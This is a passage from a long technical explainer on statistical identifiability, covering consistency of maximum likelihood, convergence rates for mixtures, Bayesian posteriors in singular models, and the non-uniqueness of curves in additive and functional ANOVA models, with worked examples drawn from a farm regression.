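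For example, a normal distribution with mean θ³ and variance 1 has information equal to the squared derivative of its mean, (3θ²)² = 9θ⁴, which is zero at θ = 0. But θ is still globally identifiable, because every real mean has exactly one real cube root. Rothenberg's theorem does not apply at θ = 0, since the information matrix has rank 0 there and rank 1 everywhere else. Estimating θ near zero is still difficult, because moving θ from 0 to 0.1 shifts the mean by only 0.001. *Likelihood-based inference with singular information matrix* (Rotnitzky, Cox and colleagues, 2000) shows that estimates converge unusually slowly at such points.

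Pacini (2022), in *Identification in Parametric Models: The Minimum Hellinger Distance Criterion*, studies cases that Rothenberg's theorem does not cover. In one, an observation is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and θ. Its density is 1/θ, so the score is −1/θ for every observation. The information is the variance of the score, so it is zero for every θ and has constant rank. But θ is identifiable because it is the largest value that can occur. The theorem does not apply because the range of possible observations depends on θ.

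Another of Pacini's examples, N(θ², 1), shows that non-singular information guarantees only local identifiability. The information is 4θ², which is positive at θ = 1, but θ = −1 gives the same distribution. The only globally identifiable value is θ = 0, where the information is zero.

Global identifiability needs stronger conditions. The online notes *Rothenberg (1971)* summarise one of Rothenberg's global results, which covers exponential families, where every log-density term that combines parameters with data is linear in the parameters. If the information matrix of such a model is non-singular throughout a convex set containing all the admissible settings, every setting is globally identifiable. The model N(θ², 1) does not qualify because its log-density contains the term θ²·y, which is not linear in θ.

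### Exclusion restrictions in supply and demand

Sometimes the missing equation comes from an assumption that one variable has no direct effect on another. Let Q be the quantity of a good sold, P its price and Z the income of its buyers, all measured as deviations from their averages. Lewbel's textbook case is

demand: Q = b·P + c·Z + U
supply: Q = a·P + ε,

where income is uncorrelated with the error terms U and ε. A regression of quantity on price recovers neither slope in general, because the market sets price and quantity together. But income does not appear in the supply equation, and this assumption is called an exclusion restriction. Taking the covariance of the supply equation with Z gives

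a = Cov(Z, Q)/Cov(Z, P).

If a one-unit rise in income raises the price by 2 and the quantity by 1, the supply slope is 1/2. Changes in income shift the demand curve but not the supply curve, so the points where the two cross trace out the supply curve, as in Philip Wright's pig-iron example.

The demand equation is still not identifiable. With b = −1 and c = 3, a one-unit rise in income changes the quantity demanded by −1·2 + 3 = 1, as observed. With b = −0.25 and c = 1.5, the change is −0.25·2 + 1.5 = 1 again. Lewbel shows that any weighted average of the two equations that gives demand non-zero weight has the same form as the demand equation and fits the data equally well. Identifying demand would require a variable that shifts supply but does not directly affect demand, such as the weather in the case of a crop.

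Both equations can be identifiable without a second such variable if supply is nonlinear in price. Lewbel adds a term in P² to the supply equation and shows that shifts in income then identify both curves under mild further assumptions, unless income takes only two values. Such results depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curves, so Lewbel recommends combining them with other sources of identification.

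### Generic identifiability

The formula for the supply slope fails if c = 0, because income then has no effect on price. A single value of c has zero length on the number line, so the settings with c = 0 have measure zero in the parameter space. A parameter is generically identifiable when identification fails only on a set of measure zero. Lewbel interprets this to mean that if the parameters were drawn at random from a uniform distribution, the probability of drawing a non-identifiable setting would be zero.

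This explains why counting equations often works in practice. In a system of linear equations, identifiability usually depends on a square matrix being non-singular, and a matrix of random numbers from a continuous distribution is singular with probability zero. This argument does not apply to the acreage model because its matrix of derivatives contains zeros that no choice of parameters can remove.

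Even a generically identifiable model can fail to be identifiable in practice, because parameters set by people or natural laws are not random and may fall in the exceptional set. A farm that applies fertiliser and water by a fixed recipe is in that set. The exceptional values can also be the ones that matter most. For example, c = 0 is the hypothesis that income has no direct effect on demand.

The measurement-error example is also an exception. Lewbel recounts that Olav Reiersøl showed in 1950 that a single error-prone measurement can identify the slope if the true input and the errors are independent and the observed variables are not jointly normal. Normality, which is usually assumed for convenience, rules out this kind of identification because it relies on features of the distribution beyond variances and covariances, such as skewness.

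No simple rule determines whether the parameters are identifiable in every model with hidden variables. Structural equation models, which combine regressions with hidden variables, are common in the social sciences. *Show Me Some ID* (2025) notes that Bollen's landmark 1989 textbook on these models contained no identification rule that was both necessary and sufficient. Some classes of model have specialised tools, such as Kruskal's condition for models with hidden categories and differential algebra for models based on differential equations.

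### Identifying any quantity of interest

Basse and Bojinov extend the definition of identifiability to quantities that are not parameters of a statistical model. As with McCormick's identified questions, a quantity is identifiable if it has the same value in every state of the world that would produce the same observations. An analyst can prove that a quantity is identifiable by writing it as a function of the observations. Any function of identifiable quantities is also identifiable, so the analyst can show this for each component separately.

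Suppose an agricultural agency wants the average yield of 100 particular fields, but only 80 of them report. Those 80 average 5 tonnes per acre. If m is the average of the other 20, the overall average is

0.8·5 + 0.2·m = 4 + 0.2·m.

The definition still applies here, even though the example has no random sampling or statistical model. Everything in the formula is identifiable except m, the average yield of the missing fields, so the overall average is not identifiable. If every field yields between 0 and 10 tonnes, the overall average lies between 4 and 6 tonnes. If the missing fields have the same average as the others, the overall average is exactly 5 tonnes.

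### Which conditions can the data check?

Basse and Bojinov call an assumption "a priori refutable" if some possible observations would contradict it. The 10-tonne limit is refutable because one reported field with a yield of 11 tonnes would disprove it. The assumption that the missing fields have the same average yield as the reported ones is irrefutable because it is compatible with any set of reports. Yet this assumption is what narrows the overall average from a range to a single number.

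Most proofs of identifiability need some assumptions that data can check and some that they cannot. In regression, data on the inputs can show whether they have full rank, but not whether the noise is uncorrelated with them. Least squares makes its residuals uncorrelated with the inputs by construction, even when the noise is correlated with them. In the market example, data can show that income moves the price, but not that income has no direct effect on supply. Income is the only excluded variable, so solving for a leaves no information to test that assumption.

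Having more equations than are needed to identify the parameters allows some further checks. If a second variable also shifts demand and is excluded from supply, each variable gives its own estimate of the supply slope, and a clear disagreement between the estimates means that at least one assumption is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the assumptions hold, since both estimates could be biased by the same amount.

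The acreage model also has a spare equation, which requires Cov(W₁, Y) to equal Cov(W₂, Y), and Brunner recommends testing it. The test could detect a farmer who exaggerates acreage more after a good harvest, because that error would be correlated with Y. But if the farmer and the satellite both count a fallow field, and such mistakes are unrelated to the harvest, the test cannot detect the error because the two covariances remain equal, even though the estimated slope is too low.

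An assumption about the shape of a distribution can be especially hard to check when some of the data are missing. Rotnitzky and colleagues consider a normally distributed outcome whose chance of being recorded may depend on its value. They warn that when the variance is unknown, the model treats any departure from normality in the recorded values as a result of selective recording. If the outcome is actually skewed and values go missing completely at random, the analyst will find a selection effect that does not exist.

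## When do estimates converge to the true parameters?

Lewbel points out that a non-identifiable parameter has no consistent estimator. To prove this, suppose two parameter values θ₁ and θ₂, a distance d apart, imply the same distribution of data. Any estimator then has the same distribution under both values, as in McCormick's worst-case argument. If the estimator is consistent, the probability that its estimate lies within d/2 of θ₁ approaches 1 as the sample grows when θ₁ is true. That probability therefore also approaches 1 when θ₂ is true. But an estimate within d/2 of θ₁ is more than d/2 from θ₂, so the estimator does not converge to θ₂ when θ₂ is true, which contradicts consistency.

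This proof does not depend on how the estimator works, so it covers neural networks, Bayesian averages and randomised rules. For the farm that followed a fixed recipe, a method that converges to (3, 0) when only fertiliser affects the crop will also converge to (3, 0) when only water does.

### What maximum likelihood needs

Maximum likelihood chooses the parameter value that gives the observed data the highest probability density. This is the value that maximises the average log-likelihood

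Q̂(θ) = (1/n) · Σ log f(zᵢ; θ),

where f is the density and z₁, …, zₙ are the observations. As n grows, the law of large numbers brings this average close to its expected value, Q(θ). *Large Sample Estimation and Hypothesis Testing*, a reference chapter in econometrics, proves that the estimate converges in probability to the true value θ₀ under four conditions:

- Q has a unique maximum, at θ₀.
- The set of allowed parameter values is compact, which for a finite list of numbers means closed and bounded.
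- Q is continuous.
- Q̂ converges to Q uniformly, meaning that the largest gap between them over all parameter values shrinks to zero.

Identifiability supplies the unique maximum. Let R = f(z; θ)/f(z; θ₀) for some false value θ. Then, as long as the expectations are finite,

Q(θ₀) − Q(θ) = E(−log R) > −log E(R) = 0.

The inequality is Jensen's, and E(R) = 1 because densities integrate to 1. If θ were observationally equivalent to θ₀, R would always equal 1 and the two values would be equal. In the farm example, with input and noise variances of 1, Q is a constant minus (b₁ + b₂ − 3)²/2, so every point on the line b₁ + b₂ = 3 maximizes it.

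Other estimators may not converge to the true parameters even when the model is identifiable. For example, nonlinear least squares fits only the average of y for each x, so it cannot recover a parameter that affects only the variance of y.

Chen (2016), in *Consistency of the MLE under mixture models*, explains the remaining conditions by starting with a finite list of candidate values. Each false candidate has a lower expected log-likelihood than the true one, so with enough data its average log-likelihood in the sample is lower too. If the list is infinite, some false candidate might always have a higher sample average by chance. Compactness and continuity help rule this out because they let a proof cover all the values far from θ₀ with finitely many small regions. Uniform convergence then keeps Q̂ close to Q everywhere at once, so the peak of Q̂ must lie near the peak of Q.

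An invented example shows what can happen without compactness. Suppose each observation is a point in the plane with normal noise, and its mean lies on a circle of radius 1 at the angle 2π·θ/(1 + θ), where θ can be any number from 0 upwards. Different values of θ give different angles, so θ is identifiable. But as θ grows, the angle approaches a full turn, so the mean approaches its position at θ = 0. If θ is really 0, the angle of the sample mean is just short of a full turn about half the time. When it is 0.01 radians short, the maximum likelihood estimate of θ is about 627. More data makes this error larger, because the angle gets even closer to a full turn. If the analyst knows that θ is at most 10, the parameter set is compact and the estimate converges to the true value.

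Analysts often ignore the compactness condition, which *Large Sample Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* describes as justified for estimators that remain consistent without it. Abraham Wald's 1949 theorem, in Chen's version, allows unbounded parameters if the density of every observation goes to zero as the parameter goes to infinity, which does not happen in the circle example.

Maximum likelihood also fails for a common model, a mixture of two normal distributions with unknown means and variances. Suppose one component is N(0, 1), the other is centred on the first observation, and each has a weight of one half. As the second component's variance shrinks to zero, the density at the first observation grows without limit. The first component keeps the density at every other observation above a fixed positive level, so the likelihood of the whole sample has no upper bound. Maximising it leads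 to a component that describes a single data point.

Chen warns that researchers often wrongly assume that estimates for this model are consistent. Requiring the two variances to be equal makes them consistent, and so does a suitable penalty on small variances. Chen notes that in practice the best of the ordinary local maxima usually works well.

### Convergence to an equivalence class

Without identifiability, maximum likelihood estimates can still converge to the right equivalence class, the set C of all parameter values that imply the true distribution. *Note on the Consistency of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate for Nonidentifiable Distributions* (Redner, 1981) extended Wald's theorem to this case, and *Mixture Densities, Maximum Likelihood and the EM Algorithm* (Redner and Walker, 1984) states a slightly restricted version. Suppose the parameter set is compact, and let D be any closed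 subset that does not overlap C. Under mild conditions on the densities, the highest likelihood in D, divided by the likelihood at the true value, goes to zero with probability 1 as the sample grows. The estimate therefore gets arbitrarily close to C.

The proof works because every value outside C still has a lower expected log-likelihood than the truth. Within C, the estimates need not converge to a single value. In the farm example, a program could return a value near (3, 0) for even sample sizes and near (10, −7) for odd ones, and its estimates would still converge to the line b₁ + b₂ = 3.

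When the equivalence class contains only relabellings, as it does for many mixtures, convergence to the class is enough for most people. Chen measures the distance between two mixtures by comparing their components without regard to order, which makes the estimate consistent in the ordinary sense.

The equivalence class can also contain quite different explanations of the data. Probabilistic principal component analysis models measurements as x = Wz + noise, where z contains a few independent hidden factors and the matrix W gives how strongly each factor affects each measurement. Rotating the factors changes W but not the distribution of x. Datta and Chakrabarty (2023), in *On the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Probabilistic Principal Component Analysis*, prove that the maximum likelihood estimate converges to the true equivalence class. On a compact parameter set, the covariances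 between measurements then converge to their true values, but a column of W still has no unique interpretation as a factor. Datta and Chakrabarty also clarify Redner's argument, which treats the whole class as one point but does not make clear which of two mathematical notions of closeness it uses in the resulting space.

*Consistency of MLE in partially observed diffusion models on a torus* (2024) proves that estimates converge to the equivalence class of the true parameters when a random process is only partly observed. *Consistency for constrained maximum likelihood estimation and clustering* (2023) considers clustering models that may not contain the true distribution. The estimates then approach the set of parameter values that best approximate that distribution, and these values may differ by more than how the clusters are labelled.

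Additional assumptions can make estimates converge to a single value rather than to a class of values. Frot, Jostins and McVean (2018), in *Graphical Model Selection for Gaussian Conditional Random Fields*, study networks of variables, such as the levels of different metabolites, some of them unmeasured. The data determine only the difference S − L between two matrices, where S describes direct links between the measured variables and L describes the influence of the hidden ones. Frot and colleagues prove that a penalised form of maximum likelihood recovers both matrices if, among other conditions, S has few non-zero entries in any row or column, and the hidden variables are few and each affect many measured ones. Without the second condition, a single link between two measured variables could belong to either matrix.

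### A unique answer can be unstable

Maclaren and Nicholson (2019), in *What can be estimated?*, argue that identifiability is too weak a standard for deciding whether a question can be answered from data. They prove that a parameter is identifiable exactly when some rule returns its true value from the exact distribution of the data. But a sample only approximates that distribution, so a useful rule must also be continuous, meaning that a small error in the distribution causes only a small error in the estimate. The rule in the circle example is not continuous, since θ = 0 and θ = 627 imply almost the same distribution.

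A problem is well-posed if a solution exists, is unique and depends continuously on the data, and ill-posed otherwise. Of these three conditions, identifiability guarantees only uniqueness. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard introduced these terms in 1902.

Maclaren and Nicholson illustrate this with the problem of finding a probability density from a cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability of a value at or below y. If that function is F(y) = y between 0 and 1, its derivative, the density, is 1 throughout. Now add a small ripple:

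F(y) = y + δ·sin(y/δ), with density 1 + cos(y/δ).

When δ is about 0.001, the cumulative function F changes by at most 0.001, but the density ranges between 0 and 2. Making δ smaller reduces the error in F but not the error in the density. This can happen whenever a method differentiates a measured curve.

Even an average can be unstable. Suppose 0.01% of a population has a value of one million and everyone else has a value near zero. These rare cases raise the mean by about 100, yet a sample of 1,000 people has about a 90% chance of containing none of them. Maclaren and Nicholson conclude that the mean is "essentially inestimable" if the distribution could be anything.

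This is a stricter standard than consistency. The sample mean converges to the true mean for every distribution that has one, but no single sample size is large enough for all such distributions. The circle example also has a consistent estimator, though it isn't maximum likelihood. An analyst can report θ = 0 whenever the estimated angle is within n^(−1/4) of a full turn. This window shrinks slowly enough to cover the sampling errors when θ is 0, and for any other fixed θ it eventually becomes too narrow to affect the estimate. But that takes longer the larger θ is, and the analyst does not know θ in advance.

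A continuous, one-to-one map has a continuous inverse when its parameters are restricted to a compact set. Regularisation uses this idea to replace an unstable problem with a more restricted, stable one. When estimating a density, for example, the analyst might assume a limit on how fast it can change, which excludes rapid ripples. The estimate is then reliable only to the extent that this assumption holds.

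Linear problems with a finite number of parameters are stable in Hadamard's sense, but they can still magnify errors greatly. The condition number, the ratio of a linear map's largest stretching factor to its smallest, limits how much relative errors can grow. For the farm whose inputs had a correlation of 0.99, the condition number is √(1.99/0.01), or about 14.

### Slow convergence

Under standard conditions, errors shrink in proportion to n^(−1/2), so a hundred times as much data makes them ten times smaller. A consistent estimator of an identifiable parameter can converge much more slowly than this.

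In the model N(θ³, 1), estimates converge slowly at θ = 0, where Rothenberg's theorem does not apply. The maximum likelihood estimate of θ is the cube root of the sample mean. With a million observations, the sample mean is typically off by about 0.001, so the estimate of θ is off by about 0.1. The error shrinks like n^(−1/6), and reducing it to 0.001 would take about 10¹⁸ observations. At θ = 1, the error shrinks at the usual rate of n^(−1/2), and a million observations give an error of about 0.0003.

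Mixtures with too many components have a similar problem. Suppose the data come from N(0, 1) but the analyst fits an equal mixture of N(−h, 1) and N(h, 1). Moving one component left and the other right by the same amount leaves the mean unchanged, so for small h the distribution changes only in proportion to h². Sampling error is of order n^(−1/2), so the analyst cannot rule out values of h of order n^(−1/4), which is about 0.03 for a million observations.

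In 1995, Chen published a proof that n^(−1/4) was the best possible rate for such problems, whatever the number of components. Heinrich and Kahn (2015), in *Optimal rates for finite mixture estimation*, found a mistake in it. The proof had overlooked that several components can merge into the same one. If the true mixture is close to one with m₀ components and the analyst fits up to m, they show that the best rate is

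n^(−1/(4(m − m₀) + 2)).

This formula assumes that each component has one unknown parameter and that the densities satisfy a stronger version of identifiability, which also covers their derivatives. With one true component and two fitted ones, the formula gives n^(−1/6).

Heinrich and Kahn's example compares two mixtures. The first puts half its weight at −2h and half at 2h. The second puts 80% at −h and 20% at 4h. Both have mean 0 and variance 4h², but their third moments (the averages of the cubed values) are 0 and 12h³. With h = 0.05 and added normal noise of variance 1, the third moments of the data differ by 0.0015, while the sampling error of a third moment is about 0.004 with a million observations. One analyst could report two groups of equal size and another a large group and a small, distant one, and a million observations would not be enough to determine which was right.

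The same paper also shows that, for any fixed mixture with a finite number of components, some estimators eventually reach the usual rate of n^(−1/2). The slower rate describes the worst case among mixtures near a given one, and the worst-case mixture changes as the sample grows. The worst-case rate seems the safer guide for a researcher who has one data set and does not know how close the components are.

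Estimates converge even more slowly when the variances are unknown, because a change in variance can compensate for a change in the distance between components. For mixtures of two normal distributions, *Uniform Convergence Rates for Maximum Likelihood Estimation under Two-Component Gaussian Mixture Models* (2020) finds a worst-case rate of n^(−1/8) if the mixture is symmetric and n^(−1/12) if it is not, ignoring logarithmic factors. The table below shows these rates for a million observations, ignoring constant factors.

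| Problem | Rate | Value at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard parameter | n^(−1/2) | 0.001 |
| Two components fitted near one | n^(−1/6) | 0.10 |
| Three components fitted near one | n^(−1/10) | 0.25 |
| Two normal components, unknown variances, symmetric | n^(−1/8) | 0.18 |
| Two normal components, unknown variances, asymmetric | n^(−1/12) | 0.32 |

For some mixtures, parameter estimates converge even more slowly. *Identifiability and optimal rates of convergence for parameters of multiple types* (2015) identifies cases involving gamma, exponential and skewed normal distributions in which the worst-case error shrinks no faster than logarithmically. If an error is proportional to 1/log n, halving it requires squaring the sample size, for example from a million observations to a trillion. Under standard conditions, the estimate of the overall distribution still converges at nearly the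 usual rate, so the parameters can be far off even when predictions are good.

A mixture of experts, which combines several regressions in proportions that a gate sets for each input x, allows similar cancellations. Suppose y is noise with variance 1 and does not depend on x. The fitted model has two experts, which predict h − h²x/2 and −h − h²x/2, each with noise variance 1 − h². Its gate picks the first expert with probability 1/(1 + e^(−hx)), which is about 1/2 + hx/4 when h is small. The gate adds about h²x/2 to the average prediction, and the experts' slopes cancel it. The gap between the experts also makes up for their smaller noise variance. The remaining difference between the fitted and true distributions of y is of order h⁴, so n observations cannot rule out values of h of order n^(−1/8). Someone reading this model would see two groups with opposite intercepts and a rule that sorts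 cases between them, although neither the groups nor the rule exists.

Even when the number of components in a mixture is known, estimates converge slowly if the components overlap heavily. Redner and Walker consider a 30:70 mixture of two normal distributions with variance 1. If the means are one standard deviation apart, it takes on the order of a million observations to bring the standard error of every parameter down to about 0.1. If they are three standard deviations apart, Redner and Walker's figures imply that about 2,800 are enough.

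### Convergence to the wrong value

An estimate can also converge quickly to a single value that is false. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ·(b₁² + b₂²) to the average squared error, which gives a unique solution even when two inputs are identical. On the farm that followed a fixed recipe, with unlimited data and an input variance of 1, it minimises

(b₁ + b₂ − 3)² + λ·(b₁² + b₂²),

apart from a constant. The solution is b₁ = b₂ = 3/(2 + λ). If the penalty vanishes as the data grow, the estimates converge to (1.5, 1.5), even if the true coefficients are (3, 0).

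The even split comes entirely from the penalty and depends on the units of measurement. If the farm had recorded irrigation in units half as large, x₂ would equal 2·x₁ and the estimates would converge to (0.6, 1.2), which in the original units is 0.6 for fertiliser and 2.4 for water. The even split still looks very reliable, because with 10,000 rows and a noise variance of 1, each coefficient has a standard error of only about 0.005, so repeating the analysis on new data would give nearly the same answer.

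Bayesian analysis shows the uncertainty more openly, but it can still mislead. Suppose a and b have independent N(0, 1) priors and the data are informative only about a + b. Under these priors, a + b and a − b are independent, each with distribution N(0, 2), so the posterior for a − b stays N(0, 2) however much data we collect.

The posterior for a alone does change, which can make it look as if the data have measured a. Once the data have established that a + b = 3, the posteriors for a and b are both N(1.5, 0.5), with 95% intervals from 0.11 to 2.89. If the truth is (3, 0), both intervals exclude the true values however large the sample, and a reader would wrongly conclude from them that water helps the crop when it has no effect.

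When the parameters are identifiable and the Fisher information matrix is non-singular, the posterior normally narrows to a bell curve around the true value as the number of observations n grows, with a width proportional to n^(−1/2). Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory covers models that don't meet these conditions, including most neural networks. Their posterior concentrates around the whole equivalence class, with more probability near the parts of the class that have a larger volume of nearly equivalent settings around them, weighted by the prior.

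Consider a network with a single linear hidden unit, y = a·b·x + noise, where a is the incoming weight and b the outgoing weight, again with N(0, 1) priors. Suppose the true values are a = 3 and b = 0, so the unit responds to the input but has no effect on the output. We can learn from the data only that a·b = 0, which holds everywhere on the lines a = 0 and b = 0. When a is 3, b has to be very close to zero to fit the data, but when a is near zero, b can take a much wider range of values. Most of the well-fitting settings therefore lie near (0, 0), where the lines cross, and the posterior converges to that point instead of (3, 0).

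The posterior concentrates around a = b = 0 extremely slowly. Suppose there are a million observations, x and the noise both have variance 1, and the estimate of a·b is exactly zero. About 62% of the posterior probability is still on values where a or b is larger than 0.1 in absolute value. Reducing that share to 10% would take more than 10⁴⁰ observations.

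## Are the curves of an additive model unique?

A linear regression gives each input a single coefficient. A generalised additive model gives each input a curve instead, called its shape function, and adds the curves together:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_D(x_D).

f(x) is usually the predicted average for a numerical outcome and the log-odds of a yes for a yes-or-no outcome. On the farm, f₁ could show yield rising steeply with the first few bags of fertiliser and then levelling off, which no single coefficient can express.

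In the 1980s, statisticians built these curves from splines, which are smoothly joined pieces of polynomials. A neural additive model, a 2021 version, uses a separate small neural network for each curve and trains all the networks together. In both versions, plotting a curve shows how the model uses that input. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, warn that papers often present the fitted curves as facts about the world, even though very different curves can predict equally well.

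A sum of single-input curves cannot represent interactions, such as fertiliser that works only on watered land. The functional ANOVA decomposition (ANOVA stands for analysis of variance) adds terms for them. With two inputs it is

f(x₁, x₂) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂),

where f₁ and f₂ are the main effects and f₁₂ is the interaction. With more inputs there is a term for every pair, every triple and so on, but analysts usually stop at pairs because larger terms are hard to plot.

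### One function, many sets of curves

Raising the fertiliser curve by 2 everywhere and lowering the water curve by 2 leaves every prediction unchanged. The height of a curve is therefore arbitrary, but the differences between points on it are the same in every version. If a second bag of fertiliser adds half a tonne on one version of the curve, it adds half a tonne on all of them. Choosing the height is a free normalisation in Lewbel's sense, as long as nobody interprets the height itself, for example by claiming that two bags "contribute" one tonne.

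Interactions cause more trouble. Park, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, give the example

x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ = −x₁ + x₂ + x₁(x₂ + 2).

The main effect of x₁ slopes upwards on the left and downwards on the right, but both sides are the same function, so even an experiment that tried every combination of inputs could not distinguish them. An analyst can add any function of x₁ to its main effect and subtract the same function from the interaction, or put everything into the interaction and leave both main effects flat. When Park and colleagues trained neural additive models with pairwise interactions on California house prices, some main effects came out flat, which they attribute partly to this non-uniqueness.

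### Concurvity

Moving constants or main effects around leaves the fitted function unchanged, so the model still gives the same answer about any change to its inputs. Concurvity is more serious because it lets different functions fit the same data. It is a dependence between inputs that lets a function of one input be approximated by a sum of functions of the others. Suppose that throughout the data

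h₁(x₁) ≈ h₂(x₂) + h₃(x₃).

If we then add a multiple of h₁ to the first curve and subtract the same multiple of h₂ and h₃ from the other two, the predictions on the data barely change. The farm's duplicated inputs are the simplest case, where each h is a straight line.

The more flexible the curves are, the more ways they can match each other. In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) take a standard normal variable Z and set X₁ = Z and X₂ = |Z|. The inputs are uncorrelated, so a linear regression can separate their coefficients. But if the outcome equals X₂, an additive model can fit it perfectly with f₂(x₂) = x₂ and f₁ = 0, with f₁(x₁) = |x₁| and f₂ = 0, or with any weighted average of the two.

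Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment with less extreme overlap. They drew X₁, X₂ and X₃ independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and generated the other variables from equations that include

X₄ = X₂³ + X₃² + noise
X₅ = X₃² + noise
X₆ = X₂² + X₄² + noise
Y = 2X₁² + X₅³ + 2·sin(X₆) + noise.

Only X₁, X₅ and X₆ appear in the equation for Y. However, X₅ is almost equal to X₃², so the curve X₃⁶ can stand in for X₅³. Neural additive models trained on different sets of inputs had these root mean squared errors on test data:

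| Inputs | Test error | Standard deviation over five seeds |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.521 | 0.010 |
| X₁, X₅, X₆ | 0.528 | 0.012 |
| X₁, X₃, X₆ | 0.539 | 0.009 |

The gap between the last two rows is about as large as the variation between random seeds. A rough calculation shows why it is so small. The noise in Y has a standard deviation of 0.5, so no model can have a lower error than that. The noise in X₅ has a standard deviation of only 0.05, and replacing X₅³ with X₃⁶ adds about 0.0025 to the variance of the errors, which raises the lowest possible error from 0.5 to about 0.5025. Distinguishing the two explanations is possible in principle, but would take a lot of data and very well-trained models.

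The models predict different results for interventions. If the equations describe the mechanism, changing X₅ while leaving X₃ alone changes Y, but the model that uses X₃ predicts no change.

Zhang and colleagues think a single stable model may be enough for automating decisions, which mainly requires predictable behaviour. For learning about the data, they prefer to show experts several models from the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose error is within a stated tolerance of the best model's.

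### The sum-to-zero condition

Analysts usually make the decomposition unique with the sum-to-zero condition, which requires every component to average to zero over each of its inputs while its other inputs stay fixed. The analyst must choose a distribution for these averages, such as each input's distribution in the data or a uniform distribution over its range.

With two inputs, it is easy to see why only one decomposition satisfies the condition. Averaging f over both inputs removes everything except β₀. Averaging over x₂ alone removes f₂ and f₁₂ and leaves β₀ + f₁(x₁), so

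f₁(x₁) = (average of f over x₂) − β₀.

The same argument gives f₂, and the interaction is whatever remains. Park and colleagues cite a theorem for any number of inputs: if two sets of components both satisfy the condition and add up to the same function, each component in one set equals its counterpart in the other, except possibly on a set of inputs that has probability zero when each input is drawn independently from its chosen distribution.

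The theorem starts from a function that is already known for every combination of inputs, but data may not determine that function. On the farm that followed a fixed recipe, all the equivalent pairs of coefficients give straight-line curves that satisfy the sum-to-zero condition once the inputs are measured from their averages. The condition therefore determines where constants and main effects belong, but it cannot resolve concurvity.

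### A slope that depends on the population

Even when the function is known everywhere, the unique main effect can be a poor guide to the mechanism. Take f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ again, with independent inputs whose means are m₁ and m₂. Averaging over x₂ gives (1 + m₂)·x₁ + m₂, and the full decomposition is

- constant: m₁ + m₂ + m₁m₂
- main effect of x₁: (1 + m₂)·(x₁ − m₁)
- main effect of x₂: (1 + m₁)·(x₂ − m₂)
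- interaction: (x₁ − m₁)·(x₂ − m₂).

The slope of the main effect of x₁ is 1 + m₂, which depends on who or what is in the data:

| Mean of x₂ in the population | Slope of the main effect of x₁ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 |
| −2 | −1 |
| −3 | −2 |

Two research groups could study the same mechanism in different populations, estimate everything perfectly, and publish curves that slope in opposite directions. Both ways of writing the function in Park and colleagues' example are correct under the condition, apart from constants, but for different populations. The version with x₁ is correct when both inputs average zero, and the version with −x₁ is correct when x₂ averages −2.

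Both curves are correct, because a main effect is an average. Raising x₁ by one changes the outcome by 1 + x₂, and the main effect averages this change over the population. Predicting a particular case requires adding the interaction back in, and the prediction is then the same whichever population was used.

SHAP values, a popular way to divide a prediction among its inputs, depend on the population in the same way. Park and colleagues cite a formula showing that, under the sum-to-zero condition and with independent inputs, the SHAP value of x₁ is its main effect plus half the interaction. Suppose x₁ averages zero in the population. For a case with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the SHAP value of x₁ is then 1.5 if x₂ also averages zero, and 0 if x₂ averages −3.

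### When the inputs are dependent

The sum-to-zero condition averages over each input separately, as though the inputs were independent. If they are not, this gives weight to combinations that rarely or never occur. Averaging only over the cases that do occur creates a different problem. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are each equally likely to be −1 or 1, and they agree 95% of the time, which makes their correlation 0.9. For f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, the average outcome at a given x₁ is

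x₁ + 0.9·x₁ + 0.9.

The slope is 1.9 because x₂ tends to move with x₁. The average outcome at a given x₂ also has a slope of 1.9, so adding the two curves would count the shared movement twice.

Hierarchical orthogonality avoids this. It requires each component to have mean zero and to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller selection of its own inputs, but it allows the main effects of different inputs to be correlated. In the example, the decomposition becomes

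f = 0.9 + x₁ + x₂ + (x₁x₂ − 0.9).

The last term averages to zero whether x₁ is −1 or 1, and likewise for x₂, so it contains no main effect. Both main effects have a slope of 1. If the inputs are independent, the requirement gives the same components as the sum-to-zero condition, so the slope still changes between populations.

Statisticians have known since the 1990s that this decomposition is unique under suitable conditions. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, add an explicit description of the functions that can serve as each component when the inputs are continuous and dependent. For a set S of inputs, their building blocks have the form

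(product of one Legendre polynomial per input in S) / p_S(x_S),

up to a constant factor, where p_S is the joint density of the inputs in S. The Legendre polynomials used here are a standard family on the interval from −1 to 1, and each integrates to zero.

The construction works because each building block is divided by the density p_S. To average a building block times a function of fewer inputs, we multiply by p_S and integrate. The density cancels, and at least one of the remaining polynomials integrates to zero on its own. Hierarchical orthogonality therefore holds however the inputs depend on each other.

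Ferrere and colleagues prove that these building blocks form a Riesz basis. Every function with a finite mean square then has exactly one expansion in them, with coefficients a that satisfy

C_min · Σa² ≤ average of f² ≤ C_max · Σa²

for two positive constants. A small change in the function can therefore cause only a proportionately small change in the coefficients. This gives the decomposition the kind of stability that Maclaren and Nicholson found missing from mere identifiability.

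The proof assumes that the inputs fill a rectangular region and that their joint density lies between two positive constants throughout it, so every combination of values within the inputs' ranges must be possible. The farm's fixed recipe violates this assumption, as does a data set that records nitrogen, phosphate and their total. So does a housing data set that includes the numbers of rooms and bedrooms, since no house has more bedrooms than rooms.

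The curves are unique even when the data barely satisfy the assumption, but a realistic number of observations may then be too few to estimate them accurately, as with the farm's coefficients at a correlation of 0.99. Ferrere and colleagues leave open how quickly estimates of the coefficients converge.

### Building the constraint into a neural network

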